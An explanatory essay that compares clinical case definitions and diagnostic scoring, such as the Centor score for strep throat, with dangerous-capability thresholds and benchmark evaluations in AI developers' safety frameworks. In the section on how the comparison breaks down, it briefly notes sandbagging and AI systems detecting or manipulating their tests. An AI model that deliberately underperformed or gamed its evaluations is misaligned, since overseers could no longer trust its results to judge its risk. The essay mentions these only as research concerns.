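# Clinical case definitions as a model for dangerous-capability thresholds in AI

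## What a clinical case definition is and what an AI capability threshold is

A case definition is a written rule that states which combination of findings makes an illness count as a case of a given disease. Doctors, researchers and health departments rely on such rules because most signs of illness are weak evidence on their own. Fever, for example, occurs in measles and in many other illnesses. A capability threshold is a much newer kind of rule. Companies that build the most advanced AI models use it to mark the level of dangerous ability, such as providing real help with making a biological weapon, at which a model needs stronger safeguards. Safeguards are measures that limit harm from a model, such as blocking certain requests, restricting access, or protecting the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) from theft.

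In both fields, someone has to decide before the facts are clear. Medicine has long experience of writing rules for these decisions, testing them and replacing the ones that fail, while AI developers have been doing so for only about three years. Nobody seems to have published a proposal for applying the whole clinical method to AI, so a comparison has to draw on two separate literatures.

### The parts of a case definition

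The definition of measles illustrates these parts. In NCDHHS's *Measles (Rubeola)* (2013), published by North Carolina's health department, an illness fits the clinical description if the patient has a generalized rash for at least three days, a temperature of at least 38.3°C, and one of cough, runny nose or conjunctivitis. These are the signs, and the combination rule requires the first two plus one of the other three. The cut-offs, three days and 38.3°C, turn a matter of degree into a yes or a no. The definition also excludes any illness for which another diagnosis is more likely, such as a rash that a doctor can attribute to a drug reaction.

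An illness that meets all of these criteria is still only a "probable" case. A "confirmed" case needs firmer evidence, such as measles virus from a specimen or a direct link to a laboratory-confirmed case. An earlier version, CDC's *Measles* (2010), also had a looser grade, "suspected", for an illness with fever and rash that did not meet the criteria for anything else. These grades are levels of certainty, and they let a health department act on a case before laboratory testing is finished.

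Rheumatologists often have no single decisive test, and their definitions are more elaborate. Johnson, Neogi and colleagues, in *The American College of Rheumatology Updated Recommended Methods*, describe four types of criterion that a set may contain:

- An entry criterion must be present before anyone applies the rest. For lupus it is a positive test for antinuclear antibodies.
- An exclusion criterion takes a patient, or a single finding, out of the reckoning. A fever does not count towards lupus if an infection explains it better.
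- A sufficient criterion settles the matter alone. In systemic sclerosis, thickened skin on the fingers of both hands that extends past the knuckles carries 9 points, and 9 points is the cut-off.
- Additive criteria each carry a weight, and the weights add up to a score. Rheumatoid arthritis takes 6 points or more.

Older sets were cruder. The 1982 criteria for lupus gave eleven items equal weight and asked for any four.

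### Treating, studying, counting

A disease can have more than one definition because definitions serve different purposes. Diagnostic criteria guide the treatment of individual patients. For example, a doctor diagnoses diabetes from raised blood glucose, and the diagnosis leads to a treatment plan.

Researchers use classification criteria, such as the 6-point rule for rheumatoid arthritis, to assemble similar patients for a study. Enrolling people without the disease makes a drug trial's result less clear, so designers of these criteria usually accept missing some real cases to keep out false ones. Johnson and colleagues add that the American College of Rheumatology does not support using classification criteria for diagnosis, and that insurers should not use them to restrict treatment.

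Surveillance definitions, such as the one for measles, are used to count cases. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) has recorded that before 1990, state health departments and individual practitioners often applied different criteria to the same disease, which limited the usefulness of the totals. Uniform definitions made the counts comparable, but CDC warns against using them to diagnose patients. A doctor who suspects measles on the first day of a rash, for example, should not wait to act until the rash has lasted the three days the definition requires.

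In practice, people do use definitions written for one purpose for another. *Systematic review and network meta-analysis of performance of the Sapporo criteria*, a 2026 comparison of three criteria sets for a clotting disorder called antiphospholipid syndrome, found that doctors often use classification criteria to diagnose patients. The newest set, from 2023, is strict by design and rarely labels a healthy person as ill, but it misses more patients than the 2006 set. Which of the two is better depends on whether a false diagnosis or a missed one does more harm.

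### What a test result is worth

Several standard measures quantify those mistakes. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a test or rule detects, and specificity is the share of non-cases that it correctly clears. A patient who tests positive wants to know the positive predictive value, which is the chance that the result is right. It depends heavily on the prior probability, or the chance of disease before the test. In a clinic, this is roughly the disease's prevalence.

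As an example, we can apply a hypothetical test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity to two groups of 1,000 people, one in which 10% have the disease and one in which 1% do.

| | 10% prevalence | 1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| People with the disease | 100 | 10 |
| – test positive | 90 | 9 |
| – test negative (missed) | 10 | 1 |
| People without the disease | 900 | 990 |
| – test positive (false alarms) | 90 | 99 |
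| – test negative | 810 | 891 |
| Positive predictive value | 90 of 180 = 50% | 9 of 108 = 8% |
| Negative predictive value | 810 of 820 = 98.8% | 891 of 892 = 99.9% |

The test is the same in both columns, but a positive result has an even chance of being right in the first and is probably wrong in the second. False positives come from people without the disease, and when a disease is rare, that is nearly everyone. The US Food and Drug Administration reminded users of rapid COVID-19 tests of this in a November 2020 letter, reproduced in Pharmaceutical Outsourcing's *FDA Announces Potential for False Positive Results with Antigen Tests*. At 10% prevalence, a test with 98% specificity has a positive predictive value of just over 80%. By the same calculation, at 1% prevalence only about a third of the positives would be real, even if the test never missed a case.

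The likelihood ratio separates the strength of the evidence from the prior. It states how much more often a result occurs in cases than in non-cases. For a positive result the formula is

sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity),

which for the invented test gives 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 9. For a negative result it is (1 − sensitivity) ÷ specificity, or about 0.11. To use the ratio, turn the prior probability into odds and multiply. A 10% prior is odds of 1 to 9. Times nine, that is 1 to 1, or 50%. A 1% prior is odds of 1 to 99, which become 1 to 11, or 8%, as in the table. Parikh, Parikh and colleagues (2009), in *Likelihood ratios*, offer a rough scale for positive results: above 10 is large and often conclusive, 5 to 10 moderate, 2 to 5 small, and between 1 and 2 hardly worth having. At exactly 1 the result carries no information at all.

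Some widely used tests sit near the bottom of that scale. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* (Monaghan, Rahman and colleagues, 2021) works through data on 2,162 men who had a biopsy for suspected prostate cancer. The test was PSA density, the level of a prostate protein in the blood divided by the size of the gland. At a cut-off of 0.08, it flagged 489 of the 499 men with significant cancer, a sensitivity of 98%, but also 1,400 of the 1,663 men without it. The likelihood ratio of a positive result was about 1.2, so a positive raised a man's chance of significant cancer only from 23% to 26%. A sign like this is called nonspecific because it is common whether or not the condition is present. A negative result was useful, though, because only 10 of the 273 men who tested negative had significant cancer.

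Changing the cut-off does not fix the test, because it only trades missed cases against false alarms. At 0.15, specificity rose to 57% but sensitivity fell to 72%. At 0.05, sensitivity reached 99.6%, but the test correctly identified only 3% of the healthy men as healthy.

A better solution is to use more than one finding. In Parikh and colleagues' example from eye medicine, glaucoma has a prior probability of 2.5%. One positive scan with a likelihood ratio of 20 raises that to just over a third. Multiplying this ratio by those for raised eye pressure and a damaged optic disc brings the probability above 98%. This calculation assumes that errors in the findings are independent, which is often untrue.

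Every figure of this kind also depends on a reference standard, the best available way to establish whether a patient has the condition. For the prostate data, the standard was biopsy. Johnson and colleagues describe a common substitute for when no such test exists, in which three or more experts who did not help write the criteria judge whether each patient is a case or a mimic.

### If-then commitments

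The AI counterpart of a clinical test is the dangerous-capability evaluation, which checks whether a model can do something that would help to cause severe harm. It may be an automated benchmark with a score, or a long session in which experts try to get the model to demonstrate the capability. Results depend a good deal on elicitation, meaning the tools, prompts, computing budget and further training that testers use to bring out a model's full ability. If elicitation was weak, a low score is weak evidence that the model lacks the capability. Anthropic (2026) admits on its policy history page that some of its early evaluations lacked basic elicitation techniques.

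In 2023 developers began to decide in advance how they would respond to the results of these tests. OpenAI credits METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, with first proposing what became known as responsible scaling policies. Anthropic published one in September 2023. Announcing the policy's third version, Anthropic (2026) described its principle as a conditional, or "if-then", commitment to introduce stricter safeguards if a model exceeded a certain level of capability. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level. OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind adopted a broadly similar framework, in which the thresholds are called critical capability levels.

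Under these commitments, Anthropic switched on its "ASL-3" safeguards for some models in May 2025, including classifiers that screen users' inputs and the model's outputs for dangerous content. Anthropic has since softened what it promises to do when a model crosses a threshold. In February 2026 it separated what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it no longer promises to do the latter on its own.

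Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from July, defines one threshold, CB-1, quite specifically as the point at which AI systems can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain, and then deploy, chemical or biological weapons "with serious potential for catastrophic damages". The policy gives an undergraduate science degree as an example of such a background. At this level, Anthropic commits to maintaining protections at least as strong as ASL-3. It recommends that developers across the industry make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophe, whether by using the model or by stealing it.

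OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two levels of capability. High capability could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, while Critical capability could open unprecedented new ones. A model at the Critical level needs stronger safeguards during development as well as before release. For cybersecurity, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives two conditions, either of which places a model at the Critical level. One is that the model can find and exploit zero-day flaws (ones that the software's maker does not yet know about) of every severity "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention". The other is that it can work out a new way to attack well-defended systems and carry out the whole attack itself, starting from nothing more than a broad aim. OpenAI judged in September 2026 that its model Astra was the first to meet this threshold. The wording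 of the threshold may change, as Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that a new version of the framework was on its way.

Laws in California (SB 53), New York (the RAISE Act) and the European Union (the AI Act, through its code of practice) have begun to require the largest developers to publish frameworks of this general kind.

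### How far the two line up

OpenAI's cyber threshold is structured like a case definition, with two conditions joined by "or", but the conditions describe the dangerous ability itself rather than test results from which somebody could infer it. A medical definition written that way would say that a patient has measles if the measles virus is making the patient ill, which is true but doesn't help a doctor make the diagnosis. A rule for getting from test results to a verdict is mostly missing. Anthropic acknowledges this, writing that it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold.

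| Medicine | AI |
|---|---|
| Patient | Model |
| Disease | Dangerous capability |
| Sign or test result | Benchmark score or other evaluation result |
| Treatment | Safeguards |
| Reference standard | Open question |

A capability threshold is most like diagnostic criteria among the three kinds of clinical definition, because a developer applies it to one model and acts on the result. Outsiders who want to compare companies need something more like a surveillance definition. Their situation is roughly that of US health departments before 1990, with each body applying its own criteria.

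The last row is the most serious gap. The ability to help with a weapon has no reference standard equivalent to a biopsy, so nobody can work out the sensitivity or specificity of an evaluation. Anthropic has already encountered this problem in biology, where it describes a "zone of ambiguity". Its models pass most of the tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the passes are not strong evidence that the risk is high either. PSA density was much the same, in that only a negative result was useful.

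The comparison in the first row is also imperfect, because a developer can train a model towards a test, whereas the measles virus does not adapt to the wording of its case definition. This can happen on purpose or by accident, as when test material gets into the training data. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public benchmark of cyber ability, and OpenAI was worried enough about contamination to build a second version from more recent material. Astra still did far better than its predecessor on the new version, so contamination is unlikely to explain its whole lead. Results that understate a model's ability are harder to catch. OpenAI lists sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms, among the risks it is studying, and Anthropic warns that AI systems may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate testing. Some patients also hide their symptoms, but a doctor can usually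 use a blood test that the patient cannot influence.

The disease row is also an imperfect match because the harm from a model depends on who is using it, whereas whether a patient has measles does not depend on who else is in the room. CB-1 describes a relation between a model and a person with modest training. CB-2, Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons, concerns a well-resourced team, which might have millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes. It compares what that team could do using the model with what it could do in, for example, a world that had only the best AI models of 2023. A model can therefore cross CB-1 without crossing CB-2. Medicine's nearest equivalent is probably the healthy carrier of an infection, whose danger to others depends on whom the carrier meets. A benchmark that tests the model alone leaves out the user. An uplift trial, which compares how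 well people do a task with and without a model's help, comes closer to measuring what these thresholds describe, though its results hold only for the kind of people who took part.

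## The Centor score: what four nonspecific signs can and cannot show

Sore throat is a common complaint that doctors have to diagnose from weak signs. Unlike dangerous AI capabilities, it has a reference standard and hundreds of thousands of patients. The Centor score, the best-known scoring rule for sore throat, therefore shows how well counting weak signs can work under good conditions.

### Four signs and a throat culture

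Viruses cause most sore throats at every age. Doctors look for group A streptococcus, the bacterium that causes strep throat. The CDC estimates that it accounts for 5% to 15% of sore throats in adults and 20% to 30% in children. Antibiotics shorten strep throat and lower the risk of complications such as rheumatic fever, but they don't work against viruses. The usual reference standard is a throat culture, in which a laboratory tries to grow the bacterium from a swab. This takes a day or two, and patients want an answer sooner.

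In 1981 Robert Centor and four colleagues looked for a quicker guide. For *The diagnosis of strep throat in adults in the emergency room* (1981), they recorded the symptoms of 286 adults who came to one urban emergency room with a sore throat, and took a culture from each. About 17% of the cultures were positive. The team then used logistic regression, a statistical method that estimates how much each finding adds once the others are taken into account. Four findings made it into the model:

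- a history of fever
- swollen, tender glands at the front of the neck
- exudate (a coating of pus) on the tonsils
- no cough

Each of the four signs is worth one point. A patient with no points had a 2.5% chance of a positive culture, and a patient with all four had a 56% chance. Centor's team also modelled the guesses of the trainee doctors who saw these patients, and found that they gave too much weight to the physical examination and too little to the patient's history, which supplies two of the four points.

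### Multiplying the signs

In the glaucoma example, multiplying three likelihood ratios raised a patient's probability of disease from 2.5% to above 98%. We can do the same calculation for the Centor signs using Aalbers, O'Brien and colleagues (2011), *Predicting streptococcal pharyngitis in adults in primary care*, which pooled 21 studies with 4,839 patients to estimate a likelihood ratio for each sign. If the prior probability is 15%, the signs change it as follows.

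| Finding | Likelihood ratio | Probability of strep so far |
|---|---|---|
| Sore throat only | – | 15% |
| No cough | 1.46 | 20% |
| Fever | 1.65 | 30% |
| Tender neck glands | 1.65 | 41% |
| Exudate | 2.20 | 61% |

Three of these ratios are barely useful on Parikh and colleagues' scale, and the fourth is small. Their product is 8.7, which would count as moderate and is close to large.

But when Aalbers and colleagues pooled the studies that reported a score of 4, the likelihood ratio for patients with all four signs was only 3.85, which raises a 15% prior to 40%. Even the upper end of the 95% confidence interval (2.05 to 7.24) is below 8.7.

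Some of that gap could come from comparing different sets of studies, so it is better to do both calculations on the same people. *Large-Scale Validation of the Centor and McIsaac Scores* (Fine, Nizet and Mandl, 2012) has suitable data on 206,870 patients aged three or older who went to an American chain of walk-in clinics with a sore throat. The clinics' protocol called for a strep test on every such patient, however unlikely the infection looked. Of these, 142,081 were at least 15, the age group for which Centor designed the score.

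| Finding | With strep (32,054) | Without strep (110,027) | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cough | 73% | 61% | 1.2 |
| Fever | 48% | 30% | 1.6 |
| Swollen neck glands | 77% | 54% | 1.4 |
| Exudate | 45% | 17% | 2.6 |
| All four, if independent | 12.2% | 1.7% | 7.1 |
| All four, as observed | 16.9% | 3.7% | 4.6 |

The likelihood ratios and the last two rows were calculated from the published counts. In this group 23% had strep, so a ratio of 7.1 predicts that 67% of patients with all four signs would test positive, but 57% did.

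### Why the product is too high

Multiplying likelihood ratios is only correct if the signs are conditionally independent. Among people with strep, those with a fever must be no more or less likely to have swollen glands than those without one, and the same must be true among people without strep. Across all patients, the signs will go together because strep causes all of them. But if they also go together among people without strep, multiplying the ratios is no longer correct.

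The four signs tend to occur together. If they were independent, about 1,900 of the 110,027 patients without strep would have had all four by chance, but 4,031 did. The signs also clustered among patients with strep, where 5,431 had all four and independence predicts about 3,900, a proportionally smaller excess. If the clustering had been equally strong in both groups, it would have cancelled out. Because it was stronger among patients without strep, having all four signs is weaker evidence of strep than the separate signs suggest. This is called conditional dependence. Two signs tend to be right or wrong together, so the second adds less evidence than it seems to.

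Centor offered a likely reason in a commentary published with the 2012 study. In unpublished data on almost 2,000 patients, he found that the symptoms fell into three groups. The first, which he called the inflammatory response to bacteria, included exudate, swollen glands, redness and difficulty swallowing. The second was fever, and the third was cough and a runny nose. A doctor who sees exudate and then feels swollen glands has largely observed the same inflammation twice.

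Other bacteria can cause that inflammation. Centor cited a penicillin trial that admitted only adults with three or four of the signs. About half had group A streptococcus, and another quarter had group C, a related bacterium that the walk-in clinics' tests would probably have missed. A group C infection can cause all four signs in a patient who still counts as a non-case. Centor suspected that the score detects bacterial sore throat in general, and he favoured treating adults with a 3 or 4 on that basis, though he admitted that the evidence was circumstantial.

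Logistic regression corrects for most of the overlap, because it weights each sign only by the information the others don't already provide. In the 2012 data, the odds of strep were about 17 times higher at a score of 4 than at a score of 0. Treating the four signs as independent would have predicted a factor of about 40, while the weights from Fine and colleagues' regression multiply to about 19. The adjustment removed much of exudate's apparent value and almost none of cough's, which fits Centor's grouping.

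Regression, however, needs records of all the signs and the true diagnosis in the same patients. *Conditional independence as a statistical assessment of evidence integration processes* gives the example of a doctor who combines a temperature reading with a laboratory test. Knowing how each relates to infection separately is generally not enough to combine them well. Where joint records do not exist, Holleman and Simel (1997), in *Quantitative assessments from the clinical examination*, suggest using only the most predictive finding. For strep, that is exudate, which raises a prior probability of 15% to 28%. This avoids counting the same evidence twice, but it discards any information the other three signs would add.

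### What each score is worth

The next table sets the 1981 probabilities beside those from 2012. The McIsaac score is the Centor score with an adjustment for age.

| Score | Centor, 1981 (286 adults) | Centor, 2012 (142,081 aged 15 or over) | McIsaac, 2012 (206,870 aged 3 or over) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5% | 7% | 8% |
| 1 | 6.5% | 12% | 14% |
| 2 | 15% | 21% | 23% |
| 3 | 32% | 38% | 37% |
| 4 | 56% | 57% | 55% |

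This is an impressive result for a rule derived from 286 people in one emergency room. The order held at every step, in a different setting and with less severely ill patients, though the score separated cases from non-cases a little less well than in 1981. The chance that a randomly chosen patient with strep had a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it (counting ties as half) was 72%, down from 78%.

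But a top score of 4 is poor confirmation of strep, since 43% of the people with that score did not have the infection. Only 7% of patients aged 15 or over scored 4, and they accounted for 17% of the infections. A cut-off of 3 catches about half of the infections but also flags nearly a fifth of the people without strep. Aalbers and colleagues found almost the same figures in their pooled studies, a sensitivity of 49% and a specificity of 82%.

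The low scores are more useful. In the 2012 data, 41% of patients aged 15 or over scored 0 or 1, and about 11% of them had strep. A doctor who tested none of them would avoid two tests in five and miss about one infection in five. Missing these infections is usually tolerable in adults, because rheumatic fever is very rare at that age and most sore throats clear up without treatment. NICE, which writes clinical guidance for England, estimates that antibiotics shorten symptoms by about 16 hours on average. So when doctors say that a low score "rules out" strep, they mean that the remaining risk is small enough to accept.

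### Choosing whom to test

A low score also makes a positive test less believable. Rapid tests detect traces of the bacterium in a swab within minutes. In an earlier paper on the same clinic chain, *Improved Diagnostic Accuracy of Group A Streptococcal Pharyngitis*, Fine, Nizet and Mandl (2011) assumed that such a test has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%, which gives a positive result a likelihood ratio of 16. If the test performs equally well at every score, a patient with a score of 2 who tests positive has an 81% chance of strep. A patient with a score of 0 who tests positive has only about a 55% chance, so nearly half of the positives in that group would be false. At a score of 4, a negative result is less believable, because a patient who tests negative would still have a 22% chance of strep.

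The American College of Physicians' 2001 guidance, which CDC backed, fits this arithmetic well. Under it, doctors neither tested nor gave antibiotics to adults who scored 0 or 1, and they tested those who scored 2. They could either test or immediately treat those who scored 3, and they treated those who scored 4 without a test.

More recent American guidance uses the score only to decide who should have a test. In October 2025 the Infectious Diseases Society of America (IDSA) formally recommended for the first time that doctors score patients before testing them, according to Contemporary Pediatrics' *IDSA recommends use of scoring systems to guide testing*. Its panel wrote that the main use of a score is to identify patients who probably don't have strep. The panel rated the certainty of the evidence as very low. It found only six observational studies that compared scores with doctors'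 own judgement, and in these the scores were about as accurate or slightly better. Doctors should consider testing some patients whatever their score, including anyone who has had rheumatic fever or who lives with an infected person.

In England, the decision to prescribe follows more or less directly from the score. NICE tells doctors not to offer antibiotics at a Centor score of 0, 1 or 2. At 3 or 4, they should consider either an immediate prescription or a back-up one, which the patient uses only if the illness persists or gets worse. NICE also accepts FeverPAIN, a similar five-point score. Treating at a Centor score of 3 means giving penicillin to many people who don't need it, which is acceptable because a course is cheap and seldom does serious harm. Aalbers and colleagues note that a doctor may reasonably prefer an even lower cut-off where rheumatic fever is common and other tests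 are unavailable.

### The same score in different patients

All these probabilities change with the prevalence of strep. Warren McIsaac and colleagues partly corrected for this in their version of the score, which they derived from 521 patients at a family practice in Toronto. It adds a point for patients under 15, who get strep more often, and subtracts one for those aged 45 or over.

The 2012 data show why adjusting the score for age helps. Among patients with two of the four signs, 34% of children aged 3 to 14 had strep, against 18% of people aged 45 or over. In the older group, 35% of those with three signs had strep, about the same rate as in children with two. The adjustment is rough, though. Among patients with all four signs, those aged 45 or over were about as likely to have strep as those aged 15 to 44 (59% and 57%), but they still lose a point for their age.

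The prevalence of strep also varies locally over time. For each of 82,062 visits by patients aged 15 or over in nine American markets, Fine and colleagues' 2011 paper calculated the share of all strep tests in that market that had come back positive over the previous 14 days. On average, 25% of patients with a score of 2 and 43% of those with a score of 3 had strep. But when more than 35% of recent local tests were positive, 33% of patients with a score of 2 had strep. When fewer than 15% were positive, the same share of patients with a score of 3 had it, because the lower local prevalence offset the extra sign.

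They then asked what would happen if doctors moved the score by a point to allow for this, using the 2001 guidance and scaling the results up to the whole United States for a year:

| Adjustment | Gain | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Score 1 becomes 2 when over 30% of recent tests are positive, so the patient gets a test | 62,537 more infections found | 18,446 people without strep treated |
| Score 3 becomes 2 when under 20% are positive, so a test replaces immediate treatment | 166,616 people spared antibiotics | 18,812 infections missed |
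| Score 2 becomes 3 when over 30% are positive, so immediate treatment replaces a test | 29,450 more infections treated | 312,077 people without strep treated |

The first two look like good trade-offs and the third a very bad one, although all three move the score by a single point. The adjustment sends more people for a test in the first two cases but lets people skip one in the third, and a score of 2 is too weak to replace a test even during an outbreak. The paper also acknowledges a practical weakness in the method. If doctors tested fewer people whenever strep seemed rare, the local figures would become less reliable, so clinics would have to keep testing some patients at random.

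NHS England made an adjustment of this kind by hand in December 2022, when group A strep infections, including some severe ones, were unusually common. In *Group A streptococcus in children* (2022), it told doctors that a FeverPAIN score of 3, below NICE's usual threshold, could justify antibiotics for a child with tonsillitis. A score of 3 represented the same signs as it had a month earlier, but strep had become a more likely explanation for them. NICE reinstated its normal guidance for children in February 2023.

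The opposite mistake is to apply a probability measured where strep is common to a place where it is less common. *Diagnostic accuracy of Fever-PAIN and Centor criteria for bacterial throat infection* reanalysed data from a trial in which 16% of adults had streptococci on a throat swab. Among those with a Centor score of 3 or more, the figure was only 26%, compared with 43% in the American walk-in clinics. Lower prevalence explains some of the difference, but the signs also discriminated less well in that trial. Of every 100 adults, 15 would have reached the cut-off for antibiotics, and 11 of those did not have the bacterium.

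### Carriers

A positive culture doesn't always mean strep throat, either, because some people carry group A streptococcus without being ill from it. When a carrier gets a sore throat from a cold virus, the culture is still positive. Oliver, Malliya Wadu and colleagues (2018), in *Group A Streptococcus pharyngitis and pharyngeal carriage*, warn that such patients may receive antibiotics they don't need.

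A stricter standard compares antibodies in two blood samples taken two to four weeks apart, since a rise suggests that the body has been fighting the bacterium. Few studies have used it, according to *Understanding group A streptococcal pharyngitis and skin infections*, and it takes too long to help a doctor who has to decide today. Fine and colleagues had no antibody results, so they counted every patient with a positive test as a true case. Some of the 7% of patients with a score of 0 who tested positive were probably carriers with a virus. If so, the score was right about them, and the reference standard wrongly counted them as cases.

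### Does using a score help patients?

A score can predict culture results well without changing anyone's treatment. Little, Hobbs and colleagues (2013), in *Clinical score and rapid antigen detection test to guide antibiotic use*, tested this in a randomised trial at general practices in England. The comparison group received a delayed prescription, to collect after three to five days if they were not getting better. In a second group the doctor followed a clinical score, and in a third the score determined who had a rapid test.

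The trial used two scores developed by Little's team instead of the Centor score. The first, which also aimed to detect group C and G streptococci, did much worse when the team checked it in a second set of patients. During the trial, they replaced it with FeverPAIN, which they had built from both sets. The first score had shown no benefit in 1,129 patients. FeverPAIN gives one point each for fever in the past 24 hours, pus on the tonsils, seeing a doctor within three days, inflamed tonsils, and the absence of a cough or cold symptoms.

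FeverPAIN did better in the next 631 patients. In the delayed-prescription group, 46% used antibiotics, compared with 37% in the score group, whose symptoms were also slightly milder. About one in three rated their sore throat a slight problem when they would otherwise have rated it moderately bad. Adding the rapid test had no clear further benefit. Little and colleagues suggest that this may be because the test detects only group A and misses related bacteria that make people just as ill.

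In a later German trial, *Influence of a guideline or an additional rapid strep test*, promoting a guideline that recommended the Centor or McIsaac score did not reduce prescribing in the unadjusted analysis. Across the trial, 46% of patients received antibiotics at the first visit, although only 15% had group A streptococcus. One possible reason the result differed from the English trial's is that the English doctors had prompts linking each score to an action, and followed the intended strategy in 83% of consultations. Delayed prescriptions, which gave the English doctors a middle option, are also unusual in Germany.

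The English result shows that a score can improve decisions across hundreds of patients while leaving each diagnosis in doubt. More data will not remove that doubt. The estimated chance of strep at a full score was 56% in 1981 (confidence interval 35% to 77%) and 57% in 2012 (56% to 58%). The later estimate was far more precise, but a doctor seeing 100 patients with all four signs still could not tell which 57 had strep. Counting weak signs can rank cases by probability, but confirming a case takes a different kind of evidence.

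## Benchmark scores as nonspecific signs of dangerous capability

Each of the four Centor signs is at least a little more common in people with strep throat than in people without it. But every patient in Centor's study had a sore throat, so among those patients a sore throat had a likelihood ratio of exactly 1 and could not help a doctor tell who had strep. Similarly, a high score on many of the benchmarks that developers use to look for dangerous capabilities now barely helps to tell which leading models have those capabilities, because every leading model does well on them.

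An invented example shows how little such a result should change a developer's estimate. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that its new model has a dangerous capability. On some test, 99% of models with the capability would pass, and so would 95% of equally advanced models without it. The likelihood ratio of a pass is 0.99 ÷ 0.95, or 1.04. Prior odds of 1 to 4 become 1.04 to 4, and the probability rises from 20% to 20.7%. A fail would be much stronger evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 0.01 ÷ 0.05, or 0.2, and would lower the probability to about 5%. But the model has only about a 4% chance of failing, so the test is unlikely to change the developer's estimate much.

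### The Virology Capabilities Test

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) has reached roughly this point. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the Center for AI Safety developed it to measure practical virology knowledge that could be used for harm as well as good. The current version has 279 questions, 172 of which need images. Each question lists four to ten statements, and an answer counts only if it selects every correct statement and no incorrect ones. The lack of partial credit is probably part of why experts averaged only 22.1%.

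Anthropic treats a score at or above the expert average as notable. The scores below come from two of its system cards, the reports a developer publishes with a new model. The first is the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, from June. The second is a later card for Claude Mythos 5.1, for which Anthropic had updated its version of the test.

| | Earlier version | Updated version |
|---|---|---|
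| Expert average | 0.221 | 0.221 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.47 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.50 | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 0.57 | – |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | – | 0.58 |

Even the lowest score is more than twice the expert average, so a cut-off at that average no longer separates these models. A higher cut-off would not help much. Updating the test raised Mythos 5's score by 0.03 and lowered Opus 5's by 0.04, which reversed their order, and Anthropic does not regard the differences as meaningful. A cut-off of 0.57 would have flagged Opus 5 and cleared Mythos 5 on the earlier version, and done the opposite on the updated one. There is also no reference standard, so nobody knows what score a truly dangerous model would get.

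Models that anyone can download show the same pattern. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares the company's open-weight model, Beam, with twelve others. On SecureBio's Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, all 13 scored between 48% and 61%. The expert reference is 31%, which is above the median for biologists who answered questions in their own specialties. All 13 also beat the experts on a general molecular biology test. Yet when 20 people without a scientific education each spent five hours on a written planning exercise with Beam or Kimi K3, 17 of them scored zero. Those two models had scored 61% and 60% on the pathogen test. The trial was small, and Anthropic's CB-1 threshold is about people with more technical training than these participants had, but it shows that people can fail a planning exercise even when using a model that outscores experts on knowledge tests.

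All this fits the "zone of ambiguity" that Anthropic described for its own models.

### How a test wears out

Researchers call a benchmark saturated when the best models score so close to the top that the benchmark can no longer distinguish between them. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) cites a study by Akhtar and colleagues which found that nearly half of sixty benchmarks were saturated, older ones more often than newer ones.

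Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, give a formula that explains how this happens. It underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI uses to put models on a single scale:

score = σ(α(C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α determines how steeply the score climbs. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%. When capability equals difficulty, the model scores 50%. Half a unit of capability was roughly a year's progress for the best models at the rate Ho and colleagues measured. On a benchmark with an α of 2, that improvement raises a model's score from 50% to 73% if its capability starts level with the benchmark's difficulty, but only from 98.2% to 99.3% if it starts two units above.

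By this definition the VCT is not saturated, since a score of 0.59 leaves plenty of room for improvement. Its ceiling may be below 100%, though. Ho and colleagues note that scores can level off early when a benchmark contains errors. Anthropic found significant gains from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5 across its chemical and biological evaluations as a whole, but the VCT score went from 0.57 to 0.56, so whatever the cause, the test missed an improvement that other evidence showed.

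### One ability under many names

Strong models tend to pass all these tests, partly because the tests largely measure the same thing. Researchers check this with principal component analysis or a related method, factor analysis. They take many models' scores on many benchmarks and look for the single weighted combination of scores that captures the most variation between models. If that combination captures most of the variation, the benchmarks rank models in mostly the same way.

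*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) compared general capability with hazardous knowledge in 26 chat models. The study combined twelve ordinary benchmarks, in subjects such as mathematics and common-sense reasoning, into a general capability score that captured 71% of the variance in their results. It measured hazardous knowledge with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a set of multiple-choice questions on knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. The study reversed the scores on this test so that a higher number meant a safer model, which made the rank correlations with general capability negative, at −87.5% for biology, −81.1% for chemistry and −86.0% for cyber. Models that were better at mathematics and common sense usually had more hazardous knowledge as well.

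For comparison, the ordinary benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because a combined score contains less noise than any single test. Still, someone who knew only a model's general score could have predicted its rank on the hazard tests quite well. Ren and colleagues use the term "jangle fallacy" for the mistake of thinking that two measures differ because they have different names.

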